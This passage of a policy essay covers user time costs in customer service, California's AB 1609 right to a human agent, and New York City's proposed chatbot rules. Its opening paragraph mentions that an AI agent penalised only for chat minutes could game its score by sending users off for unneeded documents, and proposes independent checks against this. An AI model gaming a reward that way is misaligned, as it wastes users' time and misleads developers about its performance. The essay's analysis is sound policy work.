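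Developers can use the same tools when they train AI agents. Sun and colleagues used effort penalties. Developers could also set a hard cap, for example by requiring that a case go to a human after two requests for documents. But if the penalty covers only minutes spent in the chat, the agent can improve its score by sending people away to find papers they don't need. Developers should therefore also measure the total time real users spend, and keep that measure out of training as an independent check.

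Publishing users' costs without tying rewards to them makes most sense for costs that nobody can measure well, such as uncertainty or humiliation. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model implies that a strong reward for what is easy to measure draws effort away from everything else. But a provider that publishes voluntarily can stop, as the Social Security Administration did when it removed its callback wait times from its website.

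| Method | How a provider could get round it | What would catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Price on users' time | Moving work to places where nobody records it, such as a relative's kitchen table | Following a small sample of users from start to finish |
| Cap | Transferring or disconnecting people just before the limit, so that the clock restarts | One clock per problem, which runs through transfers and repeat calls |
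| Publication | Changing definitions, or counting an accepted callback as a wait of zero | Fixed definitions, and an outside auditor who recalculates the figures |

A price seems right for small losses of time, a cap for harms that no saving should excuse, such as weeks without income, and publication for other costs.

### California's right to a human agent

California has chosen a 15-minute cap on AI customer service handoffs. Assembly Bill 1609, the Right to Human Customer Service Act, became law on 28 September 2026 and takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026). The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis for legislators, *Customer service chatbots* (2026), introduces the problem by stating that such chatbots are increasingly common "and everybody hates them". A telecommunications union sponsored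 the bill and other unions supported it. These unions have an interest in protecting customer-service jobs, though this doesn't make the complaints about chatbots wrong.

GovBuddy's *AB 1609* (2026) reproduces the official text of the act, which covers businesses with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These businesses may not pass off a chatbot as a person. During business hours, they must let Californian customers ask for a human through any channel the business uses for customer service. They must then make a good-faith effort either to connect the customer within 15 minutes or to give her a specific appointment within one business day. Once the customer reaches someone, the business must try to keep each hold under 15 minutes and the total under an hour. Pharmacies may instead return a call within one business hour.

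Assemblymember Rick Chavez Zbur (2026), who wrote the bill, originally proposed a stricter limit of five minutes. The think tank Reason Foundation objected in its testimony, *California bill would impose rigid limits on A.I. customer service chatbots* (2026), that this ignored ordinary swings in demand. Legislators extended the limit and added the appointment. They also dropped a requirement that firms run a complaints process for customers who couldn't reach a human, according to the drafts in CalMatters' *AB 1609* (2026).

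Business groups still opposed the bill in June. In a letter, CalChamber's *AB 1609 (Zbur) Customer Service Chatbots* (2026), they argued that time limits would push employees to value speed over care, make it harder to put emergencies first, and force firms to staff for peak demand all the time. The staffing concern is serious. A firm that normally gets 100 requests an hour, each taking ten minutes, needs about 17 agents, but it needs 50 if it gets 300 requests in an hour on a Monday morning. However, the final act lets any firm it covers offer appointments, so the firm can spread the extra 200 conversations over the next working day. The concern about hurried employees is harder to answer, because the act doesn't measure whether customers' problems are solved.

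CalChamber also asked whether a firm could connect a customer to any live representative or had to provide one who could deal with the issue. The final text doesn't settle this. A firm could argue that it complies by quickly connecting her to someone who can only apologize, like the first-level agents in Dukes and Zhu's research who couldn't give refunds. The one-hour limit on holds and escalation queues gives customers some protection, but the act doesn't specify whether the hour applies to each call or to the whole problem.

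Even 15 minutes may be longer than most people will wait. The California Senate Judiciary Committee quotes a company's survey of 594 consumers in which 81 percent would rather wait at least a minute for a person than talk to an AI immediately. Only 16 percent of that group, or about 13 percent of everyone asked, would wait 11 minutes or more. The question was hypothetical, and someone with a frozen account might wait much longer. Still, a firm could meet the limit while many customers give up and go back to the bot. Counting the people who ask for a human and leave before reaching one would show how often this happens.

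### Exemptions and enforcement

The act doesn't help some of the people with the most at stake. It applies only to private businesses, so it doesn't cover a benefits office like Nadia's. It exempts hospitals' communications about care, including billing and prior authorization, as well as credit-reporting agencies and telephone and water services that comply with certain state rules. It also exempts services with a free option and an optional paid upgrade, and it excuses firms during emergencies, outages and other events they couldn't reasonably control.

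A firm also doesn't have to offer a phone line if it has none on 1 January 2027, though it must still offer some other prompt way to reach a person. The June version of the bill used 1 January 2026. By moving the date, legislators gave firms three months between the governor's signature and the start of the law in which they could close their phone lines.

Only public prosecutors, not customers, can enforce the act, with penalties of up to $5,000 for a first violation and $10,000 for each later one. A firm's total penalty depends on what counts as a violation. For 1,000 late connections, a firm could face almost $10 million if each one counts, but no more than $5,000 if a court treats them as a single first violation, which may be less than the firm saved in wages. Business groups wanted the law to rule out penalties for each call, but the final text doesn't address the question.

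A firm meets the good-faith requirement if it uses "commercially reasonable and practicable standards" that it designed and intended to achieve compliance. This protects a firm that plans properly but briefly falls short, though it could also protect one that writes an impressive plan and then employs too few people. Prosecutors could compare the plan with the firm's forecasts of demand and actual waiting times, but the act doesn't require firms to keep or publish records of those times. Requiring firms to do both would make enforcement much easier.

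### New York City's proposed rules

New York City's consumer agency proposed its own rules on 20 October 2026. Sundaram (2026), in *NYC proposes crackdown down on AI customer service chatbots*, reports that they would apply to any company doing business in the city, wherever it is located, and to any system where technology does all or nearly all of the communicating, including phone menus. Companies would have to provide help in a "reasonable and timely manner". Penalties would be $525 for a first violation, $1,050 for a second and $3,500 for each later one. The agency scheduled a public hearing for 19 November, and its commissioner, Samuel Levine, said the start date would depend on how many comments it received.

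The proposal covers the quality of automated answers as well as access to a person. A business that offers customer service would break the rules if it repeatedly and unreasonably sent people to menus that didn't address their problem, or gave irrelevant or wrong information. According to Ashurst Perkins Coie's *New York City proposes rules for automated customer service*, failing to tell consumers at the start that they aren't dealing with a human would be a deceptive trade practice.

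The right to a human in New York City is weaker than news reports made it sound. *Mamdani takes on AI chatbot 'doom loops' in New York* (Gold, 2026) described a duty to connect people quickly to a human agent if the chatbot can't help. *Your Bot Answered. Nobody Helped* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that the city would presume a business was breaking the rules if its automated system offered no way to reach a person, but the business could try to prove otherwise. Reaching a person should take a single step, such as pressing 0, and the customer should then get an estimate of the wait. If nobody is available or the queue is unreasonably long, the business can choose one of seven alternatives, including a contact form, an email address or a callback with a stated timeframe.

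The estimate would improve on California's act, which doesn't require one, and would give callers some of the certainty that Nadia lacked. The alternatives are sensible for a small shop that can't staff a phone all day, and they may be all that some customers want. Brinsa describes a public comment from someone who had to shout at a pharmacy's AI phone system for more than four minutes to leave a message, and would have been happy with voicemail. But a business could also direct everyone to an email address that nobody reads.

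The city seems willing to enforce its consumer laws. The law firm WilmerHale warns its clients in *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) to expect more aggressive enforcement from the agency, which has gained funding and staff under Levine.

Some related laws go beyond access to a human and require a particular result. Contact Center Pipeline's *Automation, Refunds, and Rights to a Human* describes a California law that, since January 2026, has required food delivery platforms to refund customers to their original method of payment and to provide a human when automation can't resolve the issue. The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Click to Cancel Rule*, adopted in July 2026, targets subscriptions that are hard to cancel and makes violators liable for restitution as well as penalties. A right to a refund is worth more to a customer whose order never arrived than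 a right to discuss the problem with someone. Lawmakers can write such rules only where the right result is clear in advance, which it often isn't in disputes about wages or medical treatment.

### Complying without helping

| What the law requires or allows | How a firm could comply without helping | What would catch it |
|---|---|---|
| A person within 15 minutes | Connecting customers to staff who can't change anything | Test calls about problems that need a decision, such as a refund |
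| An appointment within one business day | Ringing once and recording that the customer didn't answer | Phone company records, and a required second attempt |
| An estimated wait | Always announcing a long wait, so that people hang up | Comparing estimates with actual waits |
| A contact form or email address | Sending an automatic reply and nothing else | Test messages, timed until a useful answer arrives |

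A reader commenting on Slashdot's *California To Chatbot-Weary Customers* (2026) predicted that firms would get around appointments by falsely claiming that they had called and the customer hadn't picked up. The customer would find this hard to disprove, but a prosecutor with access to phone records could see how many calls the firm made and how long each one rang.

Regulators could use AI agents to make hundreds of test calls for little money. These calls would join real queues, so regulators should make no more than necessary. They should also time the calls to match those of real customers, because unusual timing can exaggerate a problem, as the calls Senator Warren's staff made to the SSA show.

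### When measurement adds to the burden

Asking people about their burden also takes their time. If a provider sends a two-minute survey after each of a million contacts and everyone answers, users spend about 33,000 hours answering, worth about $667,000 at $20 an hour. Surveying a random sample of 1,000 people would take 33 hours of their time and estimate a percentage to within about three points, provided most of them answered.

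More survey responses wouldn't necessarily give a better estimate, because people who gave up are the least likely to respond, and a provider can improve its score by sending the survey only after successful calls or by having staff plead for a good rating. Sampling at random from everyone who started, and publishing the response rate, would limit both problems. A small payment to people who gave up might also get more of them to respond.

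US agencies may need approval under the Paperwork Reduction Act even to survey people about paperwork. There is a faster route for voluntary feedback on services, but an agency may still find it easier to guess how long a form takes than to ask the people who fill it in.

A provider should therefore use its own records first and ask users only what those records can't show. Nadia's office would then have had to ask her only about the hours away from the chat, the lost pay and the loan from her sister.
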